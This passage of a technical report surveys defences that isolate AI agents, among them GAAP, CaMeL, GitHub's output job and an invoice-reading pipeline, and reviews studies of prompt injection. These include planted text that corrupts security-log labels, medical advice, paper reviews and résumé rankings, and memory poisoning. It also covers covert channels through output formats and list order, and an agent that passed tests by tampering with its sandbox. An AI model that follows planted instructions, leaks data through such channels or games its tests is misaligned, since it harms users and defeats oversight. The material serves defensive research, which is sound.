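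GAAP also deals with the branching leak. When a plan branches on a private value, every step inside those branches inherits that value's label. If GAAP blocks a call, the error message gets the label too, so the agent can't use the refusal as a signal.

Unlike CaMeL, GAAP can write a new plan after reading some results. If the user lets the model see a private item, that item's label applies to everything in the next plan.

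Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks. Each attack succeeded on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded against GAAP. Five of the seven still worked on some tasks when a second model judged each tool call. They didn't attack CaMeL, partly because their tasks would have required putting private data in the prompt, where CaMeL doesn't protect it.

GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. Overall, it did about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks that often require unexpected steps. CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP, and AgentDyn's developers report that it completed none of their tasks. Stanley and colleagues blame CaMeL's single fixed plan.

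The protection is expensive. The table shows what one full run of AgentDojo used.

| System | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.09 million | 0.04 million | $6.68 |
| GAAP | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.22 million | 0.53 million | $21.96 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5 | 1.78 million | 1.01 million | $12.38 |

CaMeL looks cheaper than GAAP only because it ran on GPT-5, which costs much less per token than the newer model used for GAAP. CaMeL was tested on the older model because it did much worse with the newer one. Both systems write long plans, including branches that never run. GAAP averaged 188 seconds per task across the two public benchmarks, compared with 28 seconds for the unprotected agent.

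GAAP also requires the user to answer questions, an average of 1.5 per task in a test with 100 tasks. Without its memory of earlier answers, the average rose to 3.8, and one early task prompted 57 questions instead of 7. GAAP guarantees that data goes only where the user has permitted, so a user who approves everything gets very little protection. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn scores are based on such a user. More careful users would presumably see more tasks fail.

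### What these tests show about isolated agents

These benchmarks all test connected agents. An attack usually counts as a success when the agent does something for the attacker, such as sending a message or making a payment. An isolated agent has no tools for such actions, so most of these attacks would fail whatever the model did. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that an isolated agent resists being misled.

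The tests show how readily a model follows planted text. All 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent required the model to follow an attacker's instruction. Without network access, the same model would have been no less likely to follow such instructions, and would probably have put the attacker's content into its answer instead.

That kind of harm is largely missing from the published counts. When Costa and colleagues removed misjudged cases, they discarded, among others, attacks that changed some text without altering the agent's actions or revealing a secret. This was reasonable for a system meant to control actions, but altered text is the main remaining danger for an isolated agent.

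The task completion figures apply only partly here. FIDES fails tasks mainly when untrusted data has to determine the next action, which was the case for about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks but only 5% of the office tasks. An agent that extracts the same three facts from every invoice never has to choose its next action, so it should fail far fewer tasks.

Costa and colleagues used one fixed style of attack, but a real attacker would adapt. Adapting could help a great deal against the quarantined model, whose answers depend entirely on what it reads, but it wouldn't help much against a rule that examines only labels, because the wording of the attack doesn't affect the labels.

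### The output check

In each of these designs, the part that reads passes something to the part that acts. For an isolated agent, the output check happens at this point. The check should be an ordinary program outside the sandbox, because a hijacked agent could alter a check that ran inside it. Some model software can force an answer into a fixed format as the model writes it, but the outside program should still verify the result.

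The table compares some typical outputs, using the log₂ N bound.

| Output | Most it can carry | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight categories | 3 bits | File the item in the wrong place |
| An amount below £10,000, to the penny | 20 bits | Report a believable false figure |
| A note of 200 letters and spaces | 951 bits | Mislead a person or another model |
| A link with 100 free letters and digits | 517 bits | Pass data to the linked site when someone opens it |
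| Program code | No useful limit | Anything the code is allowed to do where it runs |

Fixed categories are the easiest to check, since the program only has to compare the answer with a list. The developer should also consider what each category triggers, because a label such as "urgent, pay today" gives an attacker control over a payment, while "stationery" only affects the accounts.

Numbers need upper and lower limits and a single format. "1200", "1,200" and "1200.00" all mean the same amount, so an agent that can choose between them can send an extra 1.6 bits. The program can remove this choice by reading the number and rewriting it in a fixed format. It should also sort lists, because an agent that can put ten items in any order can encode almost 22 bits in the order.

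**Free text** is much harder to filter. A filter can limit its length and remove invisible characters, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention as a way to hide data in an ordinary-looking email. No filter can reliably detect whether a fluent sentence is true or contains a coded message. The safest course is to show the text only to people who are allowed to see everything the agent has read, mark it as untrusted, and keep it away from any other model that has tools. Similarly, FIDES policies can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source for an important action and still refuse ordinary text from the same source.

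**Links and images** can send data as soon as a program displays them, so the agent shouldn't write them. Instead, it can return the number of a document from a list the company has prepared, and the output program can insert the link. If an outsider can see which document someone opens, each choice from a list of 16 documents can still reveal up to 4 bits of information.

This kind of check fails for code, because a program in the correct format can still be malicious. Whether the code can be trusted depends on what the agent read before writing it. CaMeL's program can be trusted because the planning model that wrote it received only the user's request. An isolated coding agent usually writes its code after reading other people's files, so the code is untrusted even though the agent never had a network connection. Before the code runs anywhere else, the company should test it in another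 sandbox with no network and no secrets, and have someone review it, including any changes to build scripts and settings files.

### GitHub's separate output job

The code-hosting service GitHub uses this kind of split in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent in response to events in a software project, such as a new bug report. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so the agent has to treat it as untrusted data.

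The agent runs in a job that can read the project but can't change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, the agent writes a structured request. A separate job, which has permission to make changes, checks the request and carries it out. The project's maintainers decide in advance which kinds of request to allow and how many of each. If they allow one comment per run, a hijacked agent can't delete files or open 50 reports, because it never holds the credentials for those actions.

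GitHub calls these requests safe outputs, but an allowed output can still do harm. Anyone can read a comment on a public project, and the comment is free text, so an agent with access to a secret could publish the secret there. A proposed code change may run on other machines if a maintainer accepts it. Maintainers can also let the agent contact a list of websites, in which case the agent isn't isolated, because it can send data to those websites as well as through the output job.

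### An invoice reader

The accounts department can apply the split more strictly, because it needs only a few facts from each invoice:

1. The mail server puts each invoice into a new sandbox with no network connection. A model in the sandbox reads that invoice and nothing else. It has no access to the ledger and keeps no memory of other invoices.
2. The model returns the supplier, the amount and one of eight spending categories. It identifies the supplier by its tax number, so it doesn't need the company's list of suppliers.
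3. An output program confirms that the tax number belongs to a known supplier, that the amount is within limits and that the category is on the list. It discards anything else.
4. A matching program, which can read the ledger but has no network connection, looks for an unpaid order from that supplier for that amount.
5. A member of staff approves the payments.
6. A payment program sends them to the bank. It takes the amount and the account number from the company's own records and never receives any text from the invoice.

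The category can carry 3 bits per invoice, so 10,000 invoices can carry 30,000 bits, enough for 1,500 prices at 20 bits each. To receive them all, an outsider would have to see every category, which could happen at a public body that publishes its spending line by line. The model would also need access to the prices, but in this design it has only one invoice, so it can leak only what that invoice contains. If the company gave the model access to the ledger to help it choose categories, a leak could use the full 30,000 bits.

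The output program can't check whether an amount is correct. If a supplier is owed £1,200 and a planted instruction makes the model return £1,500, the program accepts the answer because it is a number within the limits. The supplier could also have got this result by printing £1,500 on the invoice.

The matching program catches both versions because the order in the ledger is for £1,200. It holds the invoice for staff to examine. It should also confirm that the goods arrived, and mark each order as paid so that a second copy of the invoice won't match an unpaid order.

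Matching reduces the possible leak too. Since the payment program takes the amount from the order, the model can only influence whether the company pays or holds the invoice. If payments always go out on a fixed day, each supplier learns at most one bit per invoice. Many companies accept small differences between the invoice and the order, which weakens both protections. If the company accepted any amount within 2% of a £1,200 order and paid what the invoice said, a dishonest supplier could gain up to £24, and the exact sum could leak about 12 bits.

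Some invoices, such as electricity bills and legal fees, have no order to match. A person has to compare these with a contract or an earlier bill, and should look at the original invoice instead of relying on the model's figures. The software that displays the invoice must not load external content. People who approve too many requests stop reading them, so staff should closely examine only the invoices that don't match. If 95% of the 10,000 invoices match an order, staff can approve those as a batch and examine the other 500.

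The ledger may contain nothing to check the category against. A false category can distort the company's budgets or tax return, though it won't send money to the wrong place. Staff can check a random sample each month and compare each supplier's categories with those of its earlier invoices.

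## Experiments: what planted instructions do to an agent that cannot send

An isolated agent can't send an attacker anything, but the attacker's text can still spoil its answer. Researchers measure this by planting text in documents, having a model answer questions about them without tools, and comparing its answers with those it gives when the planted text is absent. These attacks need no network connection, so cutting it off would not have changed the results below.

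Planted instructions also exist outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or only about one address in 100,000. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, but a collector would copy them with everything else.

### False and incomplete answers

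Security teams use language models to sort through logs, which contain text that attackers chose, such as the usernames they tried. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 200 synthetic log entries in each test, 120 of which recorded attacks. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of protection.

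Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled harmless. Text written as if by an administrator got 68% of attacks labelled harmless when the prompt had no protection, and 15% when the prompt marked the log's contents as untrusted. Summaries were easier to corrupt. Without protection, text that imitated the log's own structure corrupted 96% of them. These summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a program that searched only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them.

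The strictest protection also limited the model to fixed labels or ready-written sentences, much like the output check described earlier. This reduced the spoiled summaries to 38%, but the model could still pick the wrong option, and the administrator text produced false labels for 33% of attacks, more than twice the rate without the limit. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the strictest protection cut the attack success rate from 27% to 12%. However, two of the four kinds almost never worked against it, while the other two, which a real attacker would choose from, still succeeded about 24% of the time.

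Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma 3 27B summarise 50 hospital discharge letters, with and without a planted passage that imposed a reassuring tone. In one case, the normal summary listed a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses, while the manipulated one contained only general reassurance.

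An isolated agent seems well suited to helping malware analysts, who already run suspicious programs in sandboxes, but a sandbox doesn't protect the agent's report from text planted in the program. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) showed that adding text that doesn't affect how a program runs can make an AI analyst misinterpret the program. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites reports from the security companies Check Point (2025) and SentinelOne (2026) of malware that carried text aimed at AI analysts. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found no earlier academic work on protecting these agents.

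### Biased judgements

Some planted text is meant only to make the model favour whoever wrote the text. In 2025, readers discovered hidden requests for positive reviews in real scientific manuscripts, presumably aimed at reviewers who have a language model write their reviews.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models review 898 machine-learning papers with and without such a request. Among the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the request raised 71% to 8 or more with Gemini 3 Flash and 67% with GPT-4o mini, but only 2% with the much newer GPT-5.4. Several of the other studies here rely on GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often the same text would work on the best current models.

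Each of these percentages covers a different set of papers, because the models started from different scores. Without any attack, Gemini 3 Flash gave 8 or more to 87% of the papers from one conference, and GPT-5.4 to 4%. An attacker gains little from a reviewer that already likes nearly everything, which helps to explain why other studies disagree about how well these requests work:

- Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple planted text could raise acceptance to 100%, but that many models recommended over 95% of papers without it.
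- *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured an average rise of only about 0.35 points over 1,441 papers.
- *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried a hidden request of the kind found in real manuscripts and could not credit it with any effect, since the model's review was already very positive.

Telling the model to be critical doesn't reliably protect it from hidden text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes informal tests in which hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically on three older models, using a sound version of one urology paper and three versions with deliberate flaws, with 30 runs per condition. With a neutral prompt, hidden text raised acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100%. With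 a strict prompt, two of the models still accepted every manuscript that contained it. The third recommended minor revisions every time and gave higher scores than before. Hidden text also made the written reviews worse, reducing how often the models found all the planted flaws from 18.9% to 8.5%.

Job applicants have a similar motive. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. When all the candidates were equally experienced, adding one flattering sentence that contained no new qualification moved a candidate up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 places with GPT-4o mini. An explicit instruction to rank the candidate first worked better than flattery on GPT-4o mini, moving the candidate up 2.4 places. The benefit shrank as more candidates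 used the trick, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished once about eight of the ten did.

In another test, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. With DeepSeek, the explicit instruction raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places. In a list of ten, a gain that large means these candidates normally ranked near the bottom and now usually came first, although Baxi and colleagues describe weaker candidates overtaking stronger ones as occasional.

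Planted text can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) reports that an explicit order to recommend a brand of earbuds, planted in one of 40 documents, made safety-trained models suppress the brand. The models' judgement is still biased, and a company could exploit this by planting such an order for a rival's brand.

### Advice that harms someone

The most serious harm comes when a person acts on the answer. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. Half the conversations contained planted text, which either tailored a bad recommendation to the patient's situation or cited invented evidence for a dangerous one. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations and 4 of the 108 normal ones.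 In a smaller follow-up, planted text led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts with each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five.

These rates probably overstate the risk from documents. Lee and colleagues put the text into the patient's own message, as malicious software in a browser might, and developers train models to follow users' instructions more readily than instructions in documents. Hauke and colleagues planted text in the discharge letters to promote a blood-pressure drug. Without planted text, Gemma recommended the drug for none of the 50 patients. It recommended the drug for 35 patients with one method of planting the text and for all 50 with another. With the latter method, the answers looked like ordinary medical advice.

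Advice to do nothing can also be harmful. In the security-log study, planted text led the model to discourage any response to a real attack in up to 39% of cases. With the strictest protection, the highest rate was 20%.

### Second readings and checks against facts

A company might try to catch false answers by having several models read the same document. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested this with two medical systems in which several agents discuss a case before deciding. They added one misleading passage to each of 591 medical exam questions and counted an attack as successful if the system switched from a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one. The table shows the average over eight kinds of passage for systems built on Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

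| System | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen | Attacks that succeeded, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents, which gives harder cases to a team | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MDAgents with a filter that looks for planted instructions | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| MDAgents with a check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

Discussion hardly helped, because every agent read the same passage and many made the same mistake. With Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. The other system, MedAgents, did somewhat better with Qwen, but attacks still succeeded 21.7% of the time.

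The filter missed persuasive text that contained no orders. Under the best existing defence, a false note attributed to a team of specialists, which looks much like a real clinical note, still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

The check against findings worked much better. It has four steps:

1. A small model separates the record into observations, such as test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
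2. Another model asks whether any of the judgements could have influenced the system's answer.
3. If so, it compares each judgement with the observations and general medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software removes unsupported judgements and the system decides again.

The check depends on separating the two kinds of statement. When the checker could use the whole record as evidence, the false specialist note counted as evidence for itself and succeeded in 33–40% of cases, compared with 10% when the checker saw only the observations. The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records and barely affected accuracy on clean cases.

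The check also removes some true information. A correct specialist note raised accuracy with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but accuracy was only 93% with the check in place. The loss was larger on harder questions, where the checker often lacked the knowledge to confirm a true note. The check was also less effective on free-text advice. On *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark that scores the clinical harm an answer could do, the check cut harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen.

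An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases with the check, compared with 54–84% without it. Isolation may help, because an outsider usually can't see an isolated agent's answers. But a supplier sees whether the company pays him, an author reads the review of his work, and anyone can test an attack on their own copy of a publicly available model.

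Sakib and colleagues assume that the observations are true, so a false test result would get past the check. An accounts department can check more reliably, because suppliers can't edit the orders it matches invoices against. A second model that reads the same invoice gives much weaker protection.

### What human reviewers catch

Companies often rely on a person to approve an agent's answer. Hauke and colleagues asked two physicians to judge 234 of Gemma's answers. The physicians flagged almost none of the summaries that left out illnesses, since nothing in such a summary looks wrong. When the planted text came in a medical image and promoted a drug, they flagged 74% or 87% of the answers, depending on how the text was planted. To catch omissions, a reviewer has to read the original letter, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

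Reviewers miss harmful advice even without an attacker. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians saw a model's suggestions as they worked. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final records. If each of those consultations had one harmful recommendation, the clinicians kept out only about 42% of them. The tool also fully removed a risk in the clinicians' own notes in 118 consultations.

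A program that monitored the model's internal state was far better than the physicians at detecting omissions. Hauke and colleagues used a second model to translate Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, into plain language. A third model then checked the translation for signs of manipulation. It flagged 98% of the omissions caused by the reassuring passage, compared with 4% when given only the summaries, and gave a false alarm on 2% of clean letters. But it caught only 14% of the most effective drug promotions, so it can't replace other checks. The method requires access to the activations, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own hardware.

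### Planted text that outlasts the task

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and planted text can get into them. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the agent reads a poisoned document, its memory system stores part of the session, and a later session retrieves that part. The benchmark changes only what the agent reads in one session, not the later requests or documents, so any effect on later sessions must come through memory.

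By the time an agent retrieves planted text from memory, the text no longer looks like something an outsider wrote. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside documents made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false facts about the user, which the models could use in later conversations after the original document was gone. Warnings in the prompt helped only some of the models. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary defences against prompt injection also leave gaps, probably because many of them inspect text when it first arrives and not when the agent retrieves it.

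Memory can also carry an attack out of the sandbox, as it could between locked and unlocked ChatGPT chats. Suppose the isolated accounts agent follows an instruction planted in an invoice and saves a note saying that Supplier A wants a monthly copy of the price list. If the department's email assistant shares that memory, it may read the note and send the list. An isolated agent should therefore never share writable memory or files with a connected one.

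The simplest protection is to reset the agent after each item, as the invoice reader described earlier does. Suppose one invoice in 100 contains planted text. If the agent reads invoices in batches of 50 without a reset, about 39% of the batches will contain at least one invoice with planted text that could affect how the agent handles the other 49. With a reset, the planted text can affect only the invoice it came in. Without a reset, the effect can last. In 69% of Lee and colleagues' manipulated conversations, the unsafe advice was still there two turns later.

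Resetting the agent prevents it from learning, for example, that a supplier always quotes prices without tax. The company can record such facts in the ledger after a person has checked them, and an ordinary program can supply them with each new invoice.

### Wasted computation and refusals

Some attackers want to slow or stop the agent, which security engineers call an attack on availability. *OverThink* (2025) plants puzzles in content that a reasoning model reads, and the model works through them before it answers. The answer is still correct, so the user may notice only the delay and the bill. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, puts the extra computation from this attack at up to 46 times the normal amount. At that rate, an invoice that normally takes 20 seconds would take about 15 minutes, and 100 such invoices would occupy one agent for more than a day.

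Isolation removes one version of this attack. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a method that makes each tool call trigger more calls, but it works only if the attacker controls one of the agent's tools. An isolated agent that uses only the company's own tools doesn't give the attacker that opportunity.

A time limit stops the rest from spreading. With a limit of one minute per invoice, those 100 invoices would take less than two hours. The company must then decide what to do with the unfinished ones. A supplier who jams his own invoice only delays his own payment, but an intruder would benefit if the security agent skipped the log entry that recorded his attack.

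The same problem affects filters that block suspicious documents. Two of the detectors that Sakib and colleagues tested leave a flagged record without an answer, so anyone who can add suspicious text to a record can stop the system from processing it. An attacker may not need a filter, since *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) found text that makes a reasoning model stop and return an empty answer. The software around the agent should send blocked, unfinished and empty results to a person and never treat them as a sign that there was nothing to report.

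## Measured performance offline, and the tasks that suit an isolated agent

Cutting off an agent's network access is worthwhile only if the agent can still do its job. Researchers have tested this mostly by having agents answer difficult questions from a fixed collection of documents and write code in a sandbox without internet access. Current agents do well at both, as long as the sandbox already contains what they need.

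### Searching a fixed collection

OpenAI's BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turns it into an offline test. It uses 100,195 saved web pages and keeps the 830 questions for which people could confirm that those pages contained all the evidence. On average, each question has about six pages of evidence and 76 pages that look relevant but don't help.

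The choice of search tool made a large difference. BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25 and 70.1% with an embedding model. GPT-4.1's main difficulty was finding the evidence. It answered only 35.4% of the questions even with the embedding model, but 93.5% when Chen and colleagues gave it the evidence directly.

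Later work got good results without an embedding model. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) raised GPT-5's score with BM25 from 58.3% to 74.6% by tuning the formula and letting the agent see more results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Semantic Similarity*, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordinary command-line tools that search files for exact words. It answered 80.0% of the questions, compared with 69.0% with an embedding model, and the whole test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. This method suits an isolated agent because it needs only a shell and a folder of files, with no index to rebuild when the files change, but it becomes harder to use as the collection grows.

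Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, built a search tool for larger collections:

1. An embedding model picks the 300 passages closest to the query.
2. A second model compares the query with each passage in more detail and keeps the ten best.
3. The agent receives only the most relevant snippet from each passage. It can ask for the surrounding text, and the tool doesn't send the same snippet twice.

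A research agent with 30 billion parameters answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, 62.6% with a plain embedding search, and 80.1% with the full tool. The table compares two other models on three collections and gives GPT-5.4's results with Tongyi DeepResearch, an earlier set of search tools.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | GPT-5.4, earlier tools | GPT-5.4, CORE | Qwen3.8-27B, CORE |
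|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages saved for these questions | 100,195 | 830 | 84.7% | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| English Wikipedia | 6.1 million | 232 | 30.2% | 51.3% | 34.1% |
| ClimbMix, a general collection of web text | 553 million | 57 | 50.9% | 68.4% | 35.1% |

The questions differ between rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of collection size. GPT-5.4 did better on ClimbMix than on Wikipedia, although ClimbMix is about 90 times larger. One likely reason is that ClimbMix has an average of 117 relevant documents per question, while Wikipedia has fewer than two. A company that builds its own collection should therefore include several sources for the same fact where it can.

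A company could run Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on its own hardware, as it would have to behind a data diode. The model nearly matches GPT-5.4 on the smallest collection but gets only about half as many answers right on the largest. The strictest form of isolation therefore reduces accuracy only slightly when the agent searches a small, well-chosen set of documents, but by a lot when it has to search a copy of the web.

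### What the collection leaves out

These tests include only questions that the collection can answer, and a company can't count on that. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, tried to transfer the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix. They accepted only 80 questions and left 37 of those unchanged. They required the documents to support every clue and rule out other plausible answers, so an agent could probably answer more than 80. But the result suggests that even half a billion pages, gathered for another purpose, often lack a fact that a particular question needs.

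A small collection chosen for the task can do better than the live web. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked an open research agent, DR Tulu, to identify scientific papers from descriptions of their contents. It found 42.0% of them with live web search and 81.2% with BM25 on local collections of roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers per field. GPT-5 found 71.7% with live web search. The comparison favors the offline agent, since the researchers started each collection with the papers it had to find. BM25 also beat two embedding models in this test, partly because DR Tulu writes its searches as strings of keywords. Chen and colleagues found that embedding models beat BM25 with their agents, so a company should try both methods on its own documents.

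A model's memory can fill some gaps, but not for recent events. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 79% of the 423 questions in CMASS from memory and 92% when it could search ClimbMix. According to *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), agents could answer up to 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions without searching, but less than 2% of a new set based on recent information. When the researchers removed the supporting evidence from the search results, agents did worse than with no search. An isolated agent should therefore be allowed to answer "not found", and the company should treat that answer as a request for more documents.

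Smaller models also tend to leave things out. Some CMASS questions ask for every item that meets a condition. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accepted incomplete lists on one set of questions, the score of Gemma 4 31B, another open model, rose by 15.5 percentage points, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose by only 2.8. An isolated agent running on a small local model is therefore a poor choice for finding every contract that contains a certain clause.

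The evidence is mixed on whether developers can also train research agents offline. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that small agents trained on stored or simulated web pages consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. *OffSeeker* (2026), however, reports competitive results from offline training alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored pages, which suggests it expects any loss in performance to be small.

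### Coding without the internet

Coding agents lose even less. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of 642 programming tasks, the sandbox can connect only to the model's provider, and web tools that run outside the sandbox are off. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, so internet access could have added at most 0.6 percentage points. The choice of model matters much more here than the connection. Kimi K3, an open model, solved 97.5%. The smaller Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2% overall but only 52.9% of the 51 hardest tasks, compared with 98.0% for Opus 5.

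Agents with web access seldom use it for this kind of work. In the experiments in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), web use accounted for less than 1% of their tool calls.

Online and offline scores are hard to compare directly because a connected agent may find the published solution. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran five agent set-ups with and without a network connection, and four of them retrieved the original source code when connected. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of writing software documentation, 31% of runs retrieved the code change that contained the answer. Another 6% copied other agents' work because the agents shared a host computer, a risk for any company that runs several isolated agents on one machine. Finding an existing fix online can be useful in ordinary work, but a company's private code usually has no published fix.

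Many older scores were also measured with less network isolation than it seems. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it surveyed blocked the network. Two systems instead limited the agent's tools, which prevents ordinary web searches but is a much weaker barrier.

Missing packages are the main practical problem. The containers in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) had no network access, so any installation that needed an absent package failed. Projects and agents often don't list every package they need. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) distinguishes hidden dependencies, which the code needs but nobody declared, from phantom ones, which someone declared but the code doesn't need. An isolated agent can't continue without a hidden dependency, whereas a phantom one only takes up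 space in the sandbox.

As with Codex in the cloud, the solution is to install the packages before the agent starts, but someone should also test the result. *BeyondSWE* (2026) uses older projects with outdated or unavailable packages, so a separate agent installed whatever was missing until the existing tests ran. The researchers turned its successful commands into a repeatable recipe and ran the tests five times to exclude unreliable set-ups. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), the coding agent is responsible for its own dependencies and can install packages while it works, but the final tests run in a fresh container that may have no network, so the submitted files must contain everything needed to rebuild the set-up. *SWE-Compass* (2025) fixes the version of each tool and fills local package stores in advance.

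Some coding tasks need packages that nobody can name beforehand. *VulnBump* (2026) tests whether agents can replace libraries that have security flaws, so it blocks GitHub but leaves package sites reachable. The agent isn't isolated, because its choice of packages is visible to those sites. A company could keep the agent isolated by copying a large part of a package site every night, but the copy would take up storage and urgent fixes could arrive up to a day late.

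**Stale documentation** is usually a smaller problem. A model may remember a function that a later version of the library has removed, and an isolated agent can't look up the change online. But it can read the installed library's source code, which matches the version in use, while documentation on the web may describe a newer one. Tests will also often reveal the mistake. The agent is worse off when its code has to work with an outside service, because the service can change while the sandbox stays the same. The company should then supply the service's current documentation and test the code against the real service separately.

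### Six tasks an isolated agent can do

Coding has good measurements of offline performance. The evidence for the other rows in this table comes more from how the work is organised and from the experiments with planted text.

| Task | How the input arrives | Output | What isolation protects | Error that remains | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising messages | The mail server delivers copies | A folder label or a short summary | The rest of the mailbox | A message in the wrong folder, or a missing fact | Fixed rules for important senders, and the original message before anyone acts |
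| Extracting fields from documents | One file at a time, in a new sandbox | Names, dates and amounts in fixed formats | Other files and company records | A believable false value | Comparison with independent records |
| Analysing supplied data | A copy of the dataset | Figures, and the code that produced them | The individual records | A bad method, or false rows in the data | Known totals, and a second run of the code |
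| Writing and testing code | A copy of the project with its packages installed | A proposed change | Private source code | A bug or a malicious change | Tests in a fresh sandbox, then human review |
| Examining logs or suspicious files | Copies over a one-way link | A category and the relevant line numbers | Names, addresses and passwords in the logs | A missed attack | Conventional detection software, and planted test cases |
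| Monitoring a sensor feed | Readings over a one-way link | "Normal" or an alarm | The readings, and the equipment's controls | A missed fault or a false alarm | Fixed limits in ordinary software |

A label on a message is quick to check, but people rarely open the folder for unimportant mail. Suppose the agent puts 1,000 messages there and a member of staff checks 50 at random. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the chance of seeing at least one mistake is about 64%. If an attacker has hidden a single message there, the chance of finding it is only 5%. Random checks can reveal routine errors but will seldom catch a targeted attack, so messages from banks, lawyers and major customers should bypass the agent. Summaries are harder to check than labels, because finding an omission means reading the original.

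When an agent extracts fields from documents, a company can check those from an invoice against the order, but it may have nothing to compare with the date on an unexpected legal letter. A person should then see the date next to the part of the letter it came from.

**Data analysis** suits an isolated agent because another program can rerun the agent's code on the same data in a second sandbox and confirm that the agent didn't make up the figures. Rerunning the code doesn't confirm that the method was sensible, so an analyst still has to read the code, or at least compare the results with totals the company already knows. If outsiders supplied some of the rows, as in a customer survey, they can distort the results without planting any instructions.

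**Code.** Tests of an agent's code must run somewhere the agent couldn't have altered. An earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro ran them in the sandbox the agent had just used, so an agent could pass by tampering with the sandbox, without changing any source code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* applies the proposed change to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. A company should do the same, though passing tests don't reveal malicious code that the tests never run.

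**Logs and suspicious files.** The agent should be able to raise an alarm but not cancel one from the company's existing detection software. Text planted in a log can then hide an attack only if the existing software also misses it. This produces more false alarms, which someone has to deal with. If the task requires running a suspicious file, the file should run in a separate sandbox from the agent so that it can't change the agent's tools or notes.

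**Sensor readings** are mostly numbers, which leave little room for planted instructions, although device names and error messages can contain text. An outsider who can alter the readings can still make a fault look normal. As with logs, ordinary software should raise an alarm when a reading passes a fixed limit, and the agent should look only for subtler patterns. A model call can take seconds, so faster responses should not depend on the agent.

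### Language models on closed government networks

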